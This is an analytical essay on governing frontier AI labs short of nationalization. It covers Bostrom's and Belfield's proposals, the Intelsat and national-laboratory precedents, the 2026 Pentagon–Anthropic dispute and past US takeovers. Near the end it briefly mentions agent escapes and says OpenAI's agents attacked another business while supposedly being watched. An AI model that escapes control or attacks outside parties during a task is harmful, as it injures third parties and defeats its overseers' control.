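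A shareholder might get very little influence. Bostrom describes three classes of shares with equal claims on profit but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote shares for founders and other key parties. If 1 percent of the company were held in 1,000-vote shares and the rest in one-vote shares, the holders of that 1 percent would outvote everyone else by about ten to one. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely as well as profits, but the founders would have to agree.

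Bostrom adds that if the company were a public benefit corporation, other governments could sue it for neglecting its mission, though in Delaware they would first have to own enough shares.

Bostrom prefers this design to a Manhattan-style national project partly because an American project would leave out the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. Rival governments that could share in the gains would also have less reason to race or sabotage the work. Private investors would supply most of the money, and the company could rely on property law that courts have long applied. He also expects power to be less concentrated, because the company and the government could each refuse to go ahead with a model.

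To compare fairness, he uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 worldwide, while he estimates global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. This difference is small and probably overstates his design's advantage, since founders and early investors own far more of a lab than of the stock market as a whole. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains somewhat further.

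Some people object to those founders getting rich at all. Wei Dai, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, argued in the LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the plan rewards people for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that it would be wrong to confiscate money from people who had followed the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 percent.

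Bostrom calls the current situation an imperfect version of his model. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 moved the industry closer to that model by letting ordinary investors buy its shares, but in June the Commerce Department had moved it further away by restricting foreigners' access to two of the company's AI models. Foreigners can therefore own part of Anthropic, but the US government may forbid them to use its best product. Bostrom expects restrictions like this, and he accepts that China would probably keep its own project going anyway, though perhaps with less urgency.

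### An American-led partnership

Belfield's partnership is the last of four institutions, which he expects to take years or decades to build:

- **National rules** would require a risk assessment before any very large training run, and later perhaps a regulator's approval. Regulators could also decide whether a lab may release the finished model.
- **An International AI Agency**, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common standards and eventually inspect data centers.
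- **A Secure Chips Agreement**, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop members from selling large numbers of the most advanced chips to countries that don't meet the agency's standards.
- **A public-private partnership** would train frontier models for the United States and its allies.

The plan relies on control of chips. Many steps in making the most advanced chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. Countries and labs that want new chips would have to accept the plan's rules. Belfield also suggests building controls into the chips. A chip might slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new digital certificate, or a cluster might start a large training run only after several parties had approved it. Engineers would have to develop these features first.

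The partnership would work somewhat like the F-35 fighter program, which Lockheed Martin leads, with allies sharing the cost and the US government getting first access. Members would order chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train one model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster for the next generation. Eventually, chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership, leaving private labs to join it or train smaller models. People in member countries would use the finished model online, or licensed organizations there would receive copies of the weights.

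Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, but he is probably right about feasibility. The largest technology companies are still paying for their own chips, so they don't yet need allied governments' money, although part of his case was that training would soon cost too much for almost any company and governments would have to pool their money.

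The allies can also offer their role in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking equipment, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to start their own project if Washington shut them out. But he doubts that East Asian governments, which depend on the United States for defense against China, could carry out the threat.

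### Comsat and its foreign partners

Congress created Comsat in 1962 to build a worldwide satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Kennedy administration wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and did not want AT&T to own a monopoly. The State Department preferred public ownership, while the Pentagon thought a private company would be faster. The compromise was a private company with some state influence. Telecom companies and the public each got half the shares and six directors on the board, and the president appointed three more.

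The other 12 directors could outvote the president's three, so most of the government's power lay outside the boardroom. Under the founding law, as reproduced in *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* from Japan's space agency, JAXA, Comsat "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government." But the same section let Congress change or repeal the law at any time. The president had to approve the company's articles of incorporation, and govinfo's *Public Law 87-624* (1962) also required him to review its activities continuously. The Federal Communications Commission regulated Comsat, and NASA launched its satellites.

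Other countries took part through Intelsat, an international body that owned the satellites and hired Comsat to manage them. Members invested money and got satellite service, a financial return, and free access to inventions and technical data. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, but the most important decisions needed another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some decisions, including budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it if the other three countries voted with the United States.

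This worked well for its purpose. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself over several years.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, adapts the Intelsat model to AI. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have a real say in a few decisions. Getting the United States to share more power later would be difficult. It could accept losing its majority in Intelsat because control of the world's most capable AI was not at stake. A government with that control might refuse to renegotiate.

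### Laboratories that contractors run

The state controls much more at its national laboratories. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, pays for most of the work and sets the mission. The contractor hires and manages the scientists, usually for a fee. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, from 1943 to 2006. AT&T ran Sandia, another weapons laboratory, for more than 40 years without taking a profit.

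The staff work for the contractor, so the laboratories can hire and pay people more flexibly than a government agency can. The government can also replace the managers without losing the scientists. After years of security and management problems at Los Alamos, the Energy Department put the contract up for competition. In 2006, a group that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over, and most employees stayed.

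Foreign scientists work at many of the open laboratories, but the weapons laboratories restrict them heavily. Britain is the main exception, because it has exchanged nuclear weapons information with the United States under a 1958 treaty.

Applying this arrangement to a whole frontier lab would be close to nationalization, since the state would own the weights and data centers and decide what to build. A narrower version seems more practical. The government could build one highly secure data center and hire a lab to run its most dangerous research there, while the rest of the lab's business stayed private.

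### Security, visibility, stopping and racing

Belfield's partnership looks better at protecting weights than Bostrom's company because American security agencies would guard its clusters, though sending copies to licensed organizations in several countries would undo some of that advantage. Bostrom would put some data centers abroad to make the company harder to seize, but this would also give spies more places to attack. He recommends it only as far as security allows, and SL5 may allow little of it. Government protection can still fail. Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, a guarded government site, and still gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union.

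Both designs would let officials see what the project is doing. Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with fast progress, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials placed inside the company, or a standing oversight board. The allies in Belfield's design would need to know when a training run was starting and how much compute it used, because they would be paying for it. The partnership could share some of that evidence with China as reassurance, though China could not join. At the national laboratories, the Energy Department keeps its own staff on site to oversee the contractor.

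In Bostrom's design, a model goes ahead only if both the company and the government agree. This is better than a national project, where only the government has to agree, but it does little if both fear losing to China. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a LessWrong explainer, a general pause on AI doesn't fit his design, and he accepts that it belongs in a different proposal. Belfield would give regulators power over training as well as release. But the US government would then be regulating a project it also led, so an independent inspector such as his international agency would matter a great deal.

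A contractor can stop work even at a government laboratory. In July 2004, the director of Los Alamos halted nearly all work, some of it for months, after two classified disks seemed to be missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The director could accept a long and costly stoppage partly because no competitor was about to take the laboratory's customers.

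American labs would keep racing each other if Bostrom's design included several companies. If it included one, the government could license only that company and let it buy its competitors. Belfield's proposal would get a similar result by directing new chips to the partnership. Neither proposal would stop China from racing, although both might make it less afraid of an American project. Public ownership doesn't necessarily end competition either. The US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos.

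### If the government is hasty or hostile

Both proposals rely on the US government to make the safety rules and respect limits on its own power. A hostile government might seize a company or punish its owners, and a hasty one might approve a dangerous model to stay ahead of China.

Bostrom proposes deterring a hostile government from seizing AI companies by making the consequences worse. Defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. He doubts that this would be enough for AI companies, which will employ relatively few people and may be blamed for job losses. He would therefore encourage influential people in many countries to buy shares, so that they would lose money if the government took over. Treaties and overseas holding companies could add some legal protection. He also suggests that data centers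 in the United States keep running only while enough foreign governments send them signed messages. If two-thirds of those governments objected to a seizure, for example, they could shut the machines down.

Congress seems unlikely to accept that last idea. The wider shareholding is more realistic, but rich and powerful investors who would fight a seizure might also fight a safety rule that lowered the share price. Critics also doubt that Washington can credibly promise to leave the company alone. Bostrom replies that this makes his model less likely but no less desirable, and that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. The Commerce Department's treatment of Intel in 2025 suggests that shareholders in a strategic company should be less confident than holders of government bonds.

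The company's own veto is supposed to restrain a hasty government. If officials demanded a model that the company thought unsafe, the company could refuse, at least until officials tried to use the Defense Production Act. The veto would help much less if the company was also in a hurry.

Belfield relies on the allies to restrain the United States, which would have to keep most of them reasonably satisfied because they could withdraw, and would find it hard to persuade them all to join a surprise attack. He also wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts. Withdrawal would take effect slowly, though. The cluster would be on American soil, and a model already running there would keep running after the Dutch and Taiwanese had left. Losing their chips and equipment would hurt the project over a few years, but a government rushing to a decision might need only a few weeks.

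Intelsat's voting rules gave allies a more immediate way to object, since the United States could not make the most important decisions alone. The rules still depended on the United States wanting to keep its partners, which it strongly did while it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence.

Each year, the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories must assess whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable. The law requires officials to send those assessments to the president unaltered, and the president must forward them to Congress. The directors can't overrule the government, but this process makes their warnings hard to hide from Congress. Either AI design could give the people who run its safety tests the same duty.

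## Do these tools avoid the dangers of state control?

A state takeover could concentrate power in the executive, push rival countries to race harder, drive out competition and skilled staff, and leave the public knowing less. Supporters of tools short of nationalization hope that private ownership will prevent these dangers. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best test of that hope, because the government owned no shares in Anthropic but still tried to control how people used its model.

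### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

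That autumn, the Pentagon demanded a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. If the law does have this gap, limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would not prevent such surveillance.

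The Pentagon had a reasonable argument too. An elected government decides how to fight its wars, and a supplier with a veto could refuse at a critical moment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to depend on getting permission that way. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

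Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead gave Anthropic an ultimatum on February 24, 2026. If it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

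Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this went far beyond changing suppliers. Amazon and Google both sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing, so the lab could have lost access to its data centers. Over a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

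The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, written afterwards and dated March 2. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and the day after that Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

The California case concerned a 2010 procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a company, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism,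 which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The record did not show what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic lost the other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation. The judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, they upheld the designation two to one.

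The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

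The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but other agencies may use Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases. On November 20, Michael still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

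The September ruling could affect safety at every lab, because nearly every safeguard makes a model refuse something. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, who argue that no lab can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation." They may be overstating this slightly, because the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, and a court might treat a lab without one differently. Even so, a cautious lawyer at another lab would now advise it to avoid such a dispute.

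### Rules and pressure

Officials can control a lab through rules or pressure, whoever owns it. When they use rules, a legislature says in public what a lab must do, the lab gets a hearing before it is penalized, and a court can overturn the decision. Officials who use pressure threaten or bargain with one company, which has to guess what will satisfy them. The table lists the tools roughly in order from rules to pressure.

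| Tool | Where its terms come from | Does the lab know them in advance? | Can the lab contest a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislation | Mostly | Yes, it can challenge fines in court |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State legislation | Yes | Yes, the state has to sue |
| OpenAI's terms with California | Charity law and a published agreement | Yes | Yes, in a named court |
| Conditions on public compute | A lease or contract | Before it signs | It can decline, or sue over a breach |
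| Golden share like U.S. Steel's | The company's charter | It knows the list but not how officials will decide | Probably only with difficulty |
| Supply-chain designation | Procurement law | Barely | Yes, but usually afterwards |
| Export letter of June 2026 | Export law, applied in a private letter | No | Only afterwards, on narrow grounds |
| Stake or delay agreed under threat | Private talks | No | Hardly, since the lab has formally consented |

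A binding security standard or Amodei's licensing plan would rank near the top of the scale if Congress included deadlines and appeals. The scale doesn't apply to METR's evaluators at Anthropic, because they hold no state power.

Officials can also pressure a company by threatening to invoke a law. The president would need to make findings that a court could examine before issuing a Defense Production Act order, but Hegseth didn't need any to threaten one. A company that gives in to such a threat never learns whether the order would have been legal.

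Written procedures alone did not protect Anthropic either. Hegseth announced the result four days before he signed the determination, and Anthropic waited 27 days for an injunction and six months for a judgment. Anthropic could afford the lawyers and withstand the delay, but a startup with one large government customer might have had to accept the clause within a week.

The government can act faster by pressuring a lab than by holding any ordinary hearing, as the June export letter showed. Congress could allow for emergencies by letting an official who gives written reasons suspend a model immediately for perhaps two weeks. A judge would then have to approve any extension. Banking and drug regulators already have broadly similar emergency powers.

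### The four dangers under private ownership

**Concentrated power.** Private ownership makes power harder to concentrate. Anthropic could refuse the government's demands, talk to the press and sue, and its managers kept their jobs. If the government had owned the company, Hegseth could have replaced them. Tools held by people the president doesn't control, such as the European Commission and state attorneys general, reduce the danger further. Supply-chain designations and export letters increase it, because a single cabinet member can issue them. So does a golden share that requires the president's personal consent, like U.S. Steel's.

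Competition between labs offers limited protection. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic's talks broke down. A company's limit on government surveillance works only if every capable lab keeps the same limit, or if Congress makes it law.

State control of AI labs could intensify the race with rival states, and a lab that must serve every lawful military purpose no longer looks like an ordinary business. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to treat each tie between Washington and the labs as evidence that the United States is trying to contain China. It also cites reports that the National Security Agency has used Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Ordinary safety testing probably has little effect on this danger, while SL5, with its guarded sites and government-vetted staff,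 could make it worse. Published rules that other countries could adopt might reduce it slightly.

Pressure also has a drawback abroad. The Cairo Review warns that every increase in Washington's leverage over releases makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive because Washington cannot easily withdraw them. A foreign bank that lost access to a Claude model in June has a reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

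**Less competition and fewer skilled staff**

The labs still compete, and no tool short of a merger changes that. The designation did not ruin Anthropic, whose shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on the first day of trading. But that is weak evidence of what the measures would have done in full force, because Lin's injunction had suspended most of them since March. For the same reason, she refused to count Anthropic's later growth as evidence of no harm.

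The effect on staff is harder to see. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the punishment discouraged professional debate about AI's risks. Citizenship rules would still keep out some foreign researchers, and expensive licensing would keep out some new competitors. A government with shares in the established labs might tolerate that loss of competition.

**A less informed public.** Outsiders can read Hegseth's ultimatum and Michael's email because a private company sued and a judge published her findings. Managers of a government lab would have had the same argument in a classified meeting. Evaluators who can publish and lawsuits by attorneys general also add to what the public knows, while classified contracts and secure sites reduce it.

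The Anthropic dispute became public only because the company refused. Outsiders cannot tell how many labs have quietly changed a policy after a call from an official, so this well-documented case may be misleading about how such talks usually end.

### Influence without a vote in Congress

In some ways, partial control gets less scrutiny than a takeover would. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure. A president who seized a lab today would face the same objection and would also owe the shareholders fair payment, which for Anthropic would be more than $1 trillion. Congress would have to debate and fund the purchase.

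Trump and Hegseth needed no new law or money to act against Anthropic in February. Anthropic argued, citing the steel case, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that claim, though she ruled against the agencies on other grounds. A president may therefore need Congress's approval to seize a lab but not to end its federal sales, as long as the order doesn't break another rule, such as the ban on punishing speech. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

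Equity deals raise the same worry. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the proposed government stakes in AI companies as Trump "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies." That is a guess about motives, and Altman reportedly raised the idea himself in 2025. But if a lab hands over shares without payment when no law requires it to, outsiders have little evidence to test that guess.

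Partial control is easier to undo than nationalization. Lin's injunction restored most of Anthropic's position within a month, and the June suspension ended after 18 days. Nobody could separate merged labs that quickly or return their staff and data to the old owners. But undoing partial control depends on a company being willing to fight. Congress could reduce that dependence by requiring officials to disclose within a month any demand about a lab's models, with classified details going to a committee.

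### What Thierer and Ackerman would have to show

In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer rejects both full nationalization and milder forms such as equity stakes, because he thinks even well-meant control turns political. His best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which American airlines could fly where and at what price. The economist Alfred Kahn warned that regulators come to equate the public's interest with that of the companies they supervise. When he ran the board in the late 1970s, he concluded that the only solution was to abolish it.

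Thierer's point about speech is harder to answer. He says Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. Broadcast licensing has published rules and a right of appeal, so those safeguards don't stop an official from using licensing to apply pressure. A licensing law for AI would need to bar regulators from considering a model's output on political topics, and courts would have to enforce the ban quickly.

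But the Pentagon coerced Anthropic when no federal licensing law for AI existed and the government owned none of the company. It used its power as a customer, which it would still have if Congress passed no AI laws. To argue against government control in general, Thierer would have to show that officials would have less arbitrary power without safety rules, and that competition would lead labs to prevent thefts and agent escapes without being required to. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that competition is not enough. Thierer also accepts "generally applicable regulations" as an alternative to government ownership, so he may be closer to supporters of a narrow safety law than his rhetoric suggests.

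Spencer Ackerman, who called in October for nationalizing the AI companies, sees their private owners as the greater danger. He has a point about accountability, since nobody elected Amodei or Altman, and the two limits Anthropic defended are company policy, which its managers could drop. OpenAI's agents also attacked another business while a private company was supposed to be watching them.

Still, the Pentagon dispute is a problem for Ackerman's argument. Anthropic wanted to keep its model from being used for mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and the government wanted those restrictions removed. If the government had owned Anthropic in February, Hegseth could have ordered their removal, and there would have been no independent company to sue him. Ackerman would have to show that Congress and the courts could restrain a government-owned lab better than they restrained Hegseth. The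 most convincing evidence would be a law banning those two uses, but Congress could pass one now without buying a lab.

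## Do they prevent a takeover, or only delay it?

A Congress that could solve a problem with a narrow law might still take over the labs if it were frightened enough. Partial tools could affect the chance of that in three ways:

- They could remove the reasons for a takeover. Calls for one should then fade as the tools get stronger, and officials should respond to a crisis by tightening the rules.
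- They could only postpone it. The tools would cope with ordinary problems until a shock overwhelmed them, so takeovers should follow big shocks however good the earlier rules were.
- They could prepare it. Inspectors would learn how labs work, agencies would get used to giving them orders, and government lawyers would know which laws to cite. Takeovers should then come sooner and more easily where the state was already deeply involved.

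All three can be true at once, because a tool may make a crisis less likely but a takeover more likely if a crisis comes. To use invented numbers, if partial tools cut the chance of a serious AI crisis over ten years from 40 to 20 percent, but raised the chance that such a crisis ends in a takeover from 30 to 50 percent, the overall chance of a takeover would fall only from 12 to 10 percent.

### Four American takeovers

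No government has taken over a frontier lab, so the evidence has to come from other industries.

| | Government's role beforehand | What set off the takeover | Money involved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Regulated rates | Wartime congestion | Government lost over $1 billion | Owners got them back in 1920 |
| General Motors, 2009 | Ordinary regulation | The company ran out of cash | $49.5 billion spent, about $39 billion recovered | Treasury sold its last shares in 2013 |
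| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Federal charters, their own regulator | Mortgage losses | $191 billion paid in, over $300 billion paid back | Still under government control |
| Airport screening, 2001 | Set rules for private screeners | The September 11 attacks | One hiring contract grew from $104 million to $741 million | Still federal at most airports |

The Interstate Commerce Commission had regulated the railroads for 30 years before President Wilson took them over. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, railroad executives formed a board to run their lines voluntarily as one system. The board couldn't force companies to give up traffic to competitors, and loaded cars piled up near the eastern ports. Wilson took control on December 28 under a 1916 law.

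Congress guaranteed the owners their average income from the three years before the takeover. It also required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. The owners got them back on March 1, 1920, but the Interstate Commerce Commission gained new powers over minimum rates, share issues and line closures. In this case, a full takeover led to stronger partial control.

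As with the railroads, competition and antitrust law make it hard for labs to act together, even when their leaders want to. But a railroad could survive two years of clumsy management because its tracks couldn't be moved and its technology changed slowly, while a lab might fall behind in a few months.

Partial government control did little to prepare for the rescue of General Motors. In December 2008, President Bush lent GM $13.4 billion, which postponed its bankruptcy by about five months. The Obama administration pushed out GM's chief executive in March 2009, before the government owned any shares. The Treasury then took 61 percent of the reorganized company but mostly left managers to run it.

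A lab with huge bills and worried suppliers could fail much as GM did. But GM's factories and designs kept much of their value while the government reorganized the company, whereas a model can be outdated within months. Ford stayed private throughout GM's rescue, so rescuing one lab would not necessarily affect its competitors.

The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the best evidence that lesser powers can prepare a takeover. In July 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for authority to support them, and told senators that he probably wouldn't have to use a power that big if investors knew he had it. Congress granted the authority in a law that President Bush signed on July 30. The same law created a stronger regulator, which took control of both companies on September 6, less than six weeks later.

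Still, the companies owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion in mortgages, and the government would almost certainly have rescued them somehow. The law probably affected the speed and form of the takeover more than whether it happened. Labs could end up in a similar position if banks, agencies and the armed forces came to rely on their models, because investors would then expect a rescue.

**Airport screening.** Before 2001, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers, under federal rules. Pay was low, and annual staff turnover exceeded 100% at many large airports. In 1996, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to certify these companies, but the agency still hadn't finished the rule for doing so by the September 11 attacks. Ten weeks after the attacks, Congress made screening a federal job.

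The rules on September 11 allowed passengers to carry small knives, so Congress could have changed the rules and kept the private screeners. But after an attack on that scale, legislators wanted a more visible change, so they had the government take over airport screening and left the airlines private. Congress could likewise put federal staff in charge of guarding model weights or testing models and leave the AI labs private.

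A shock came before each of these takeovers, so the cases better support the view that partial tools delay a takeover than that they prevent one. Preparation helps explain why the government could move so quickly against the railroads and the mortgage companies. But these cases were chosen because a takeover happened, so they can't show how often partial tools prevented one. In 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a privately owned nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Regulators tightened training and inspection, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants, but the government did not take over the power companies. A serious failure therefore doesn't always lead to a takeover, though the government might have acted differently if the accident had killed thousands of people.

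The events of 2026 mostly support the view that one intervention leads to another. The Cairo Review expects the dispute over Fable 5 to strengthen the case for formal reviews and mandatory reporting. It describes three stages of growing control, in which the government first sees what labs are doing, then sets conditions on what they may do, and finally brings them into classified work. It thinks hard nationalization would become a serious option only after those stages failed or a crisis struck, and that labs are more likely to stay private under heavy supervision.

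Calls for nationalization have not faded either. Ackerman published his a month after the White House Accord. But the Accord is voluntary, so his call is weak evidence about whether binding rules would satisfy people like him.

### Could a president seize a lab suddenly?

The Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling would be an obstacle for a president who wanted to seize a lab without authorization from Congress. Truman seized the steel mills on April 8 of that year to prevent a strike, and the Court ruled against him, six to three, on June 2. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in a test that courts still rely on, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

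Truman's lawyers had a statute available, the Defense Production Act, which then included a power to requisition property, but they called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the emergency. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the act's powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A judge could take this as a sign that Congress doesn't want presidents to seize companies under the act.

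A president can avoid the legal limits on seizing a company by getting the company's consent. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* distinguishes Truman's seizure of the steel mills from the recent deals with Intel and U.S. Steel on this basis. Consent is a weak protection if the government threatened the company first, as a shareholder lawsuit over the Intel deal alleges it did.

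The government could still get much of what it wants from a lab through what remains of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that the act lets the president put government orders first and also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president chooses. If the president allocated most of a lab's computing to the Pentagon, the owners would still have the company, but it would have little to sell.

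Such an order might not survive in court. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and judges have become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. Companies can normally refuse an order for something they don't supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. But a lab that disobeyed would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to halt the order on an emergency basis.

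The act may also lapse again soon. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft would extend most of it only to December 11, 2026, when the current government funding law also expires. A short lapse would not matter much in an emergency, because Congress has revived the act before.

### The price of a lab

The government would also have to compensate a lab's owners. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts the figure at $1.8 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. It also reports that OpenAI wants a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round. Even at the lower figure for Anthropic, buying both labs would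 cost more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year.

Defense Production Act funding could not cover a takeover of Anthropic. The fund that pays for the act's loans and purchases may carry over only $750 million from year to year, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request under the act was about $30.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The full request would buy about 2 percent of the company.

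Calling the purchase a tax might not help. Reason (2026) argues that Senator Sanders's plan to take half the shares of AI companies is plainly a seizure, because control is one of its main goals. If the label were enough, the government could take someone's house and call it a tax paid in kind. Labs make similar claims against much milder measures. xAI argued that California's training-data law took its trade secrets without payment. A federal court refused in March to suspend the law, and xAI appealed (Lawfare).

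The government could reduce the cost by taking control temporarily, as it did with the railroads. The railroad formula was based on past earnings, so Anthropic's owners would get very little under it, because the company has only recently started to make money. WGCU reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating loss of $1.8 billion in the first half of 2025. The owners would argue that a fair rent must reflect what investors expect the company to earn, and the courts would have the final say. Even so, the government would probably owe far less for two years of control than for the whole company.

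Congress can remove most of the other obstacles. It made airport screening federal in ten weeks, and it authorized the railroad takeover before anyone needed it. The legal limits would probably stop a president acting alone, but if Congress wanted a takeover, they would delay it by only a few weeks or months.

### What might trigger a takeover

If an AI system helped kill thousands of people, every tool short of nationalization would come under political pressure. Congress might give evaluators more power if the lab had ignored them, but legislators would have much less faith in regulation if the model had passed every test and the regulator had approved it. Incident reports and evaluators inside the labs would still help officials find out which model was responsible and whether other labs had similar ones. A power to suspend a model for two weeks would let officials act at once without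 seizing anything. A government shareholding would help little, and it would give officials a financial reason to play down the harm.

**Theft of model weights.** A takeover can't recover stolen weights, so it would make sense only as a way to protect the next model. If the lab had only SL3 security, officials could demand SL4 or SL5 before training continued. If a spy had beaten SL5, which already includes guarded buildings and government-vetted staff, it is unclear what state ownership would add. Politicians might want a takeover anyway, and the SL5 buildings and clearances would make it easier. SL5 therefore makes a crisis less likely, but also prepares the state to take over if one happens.

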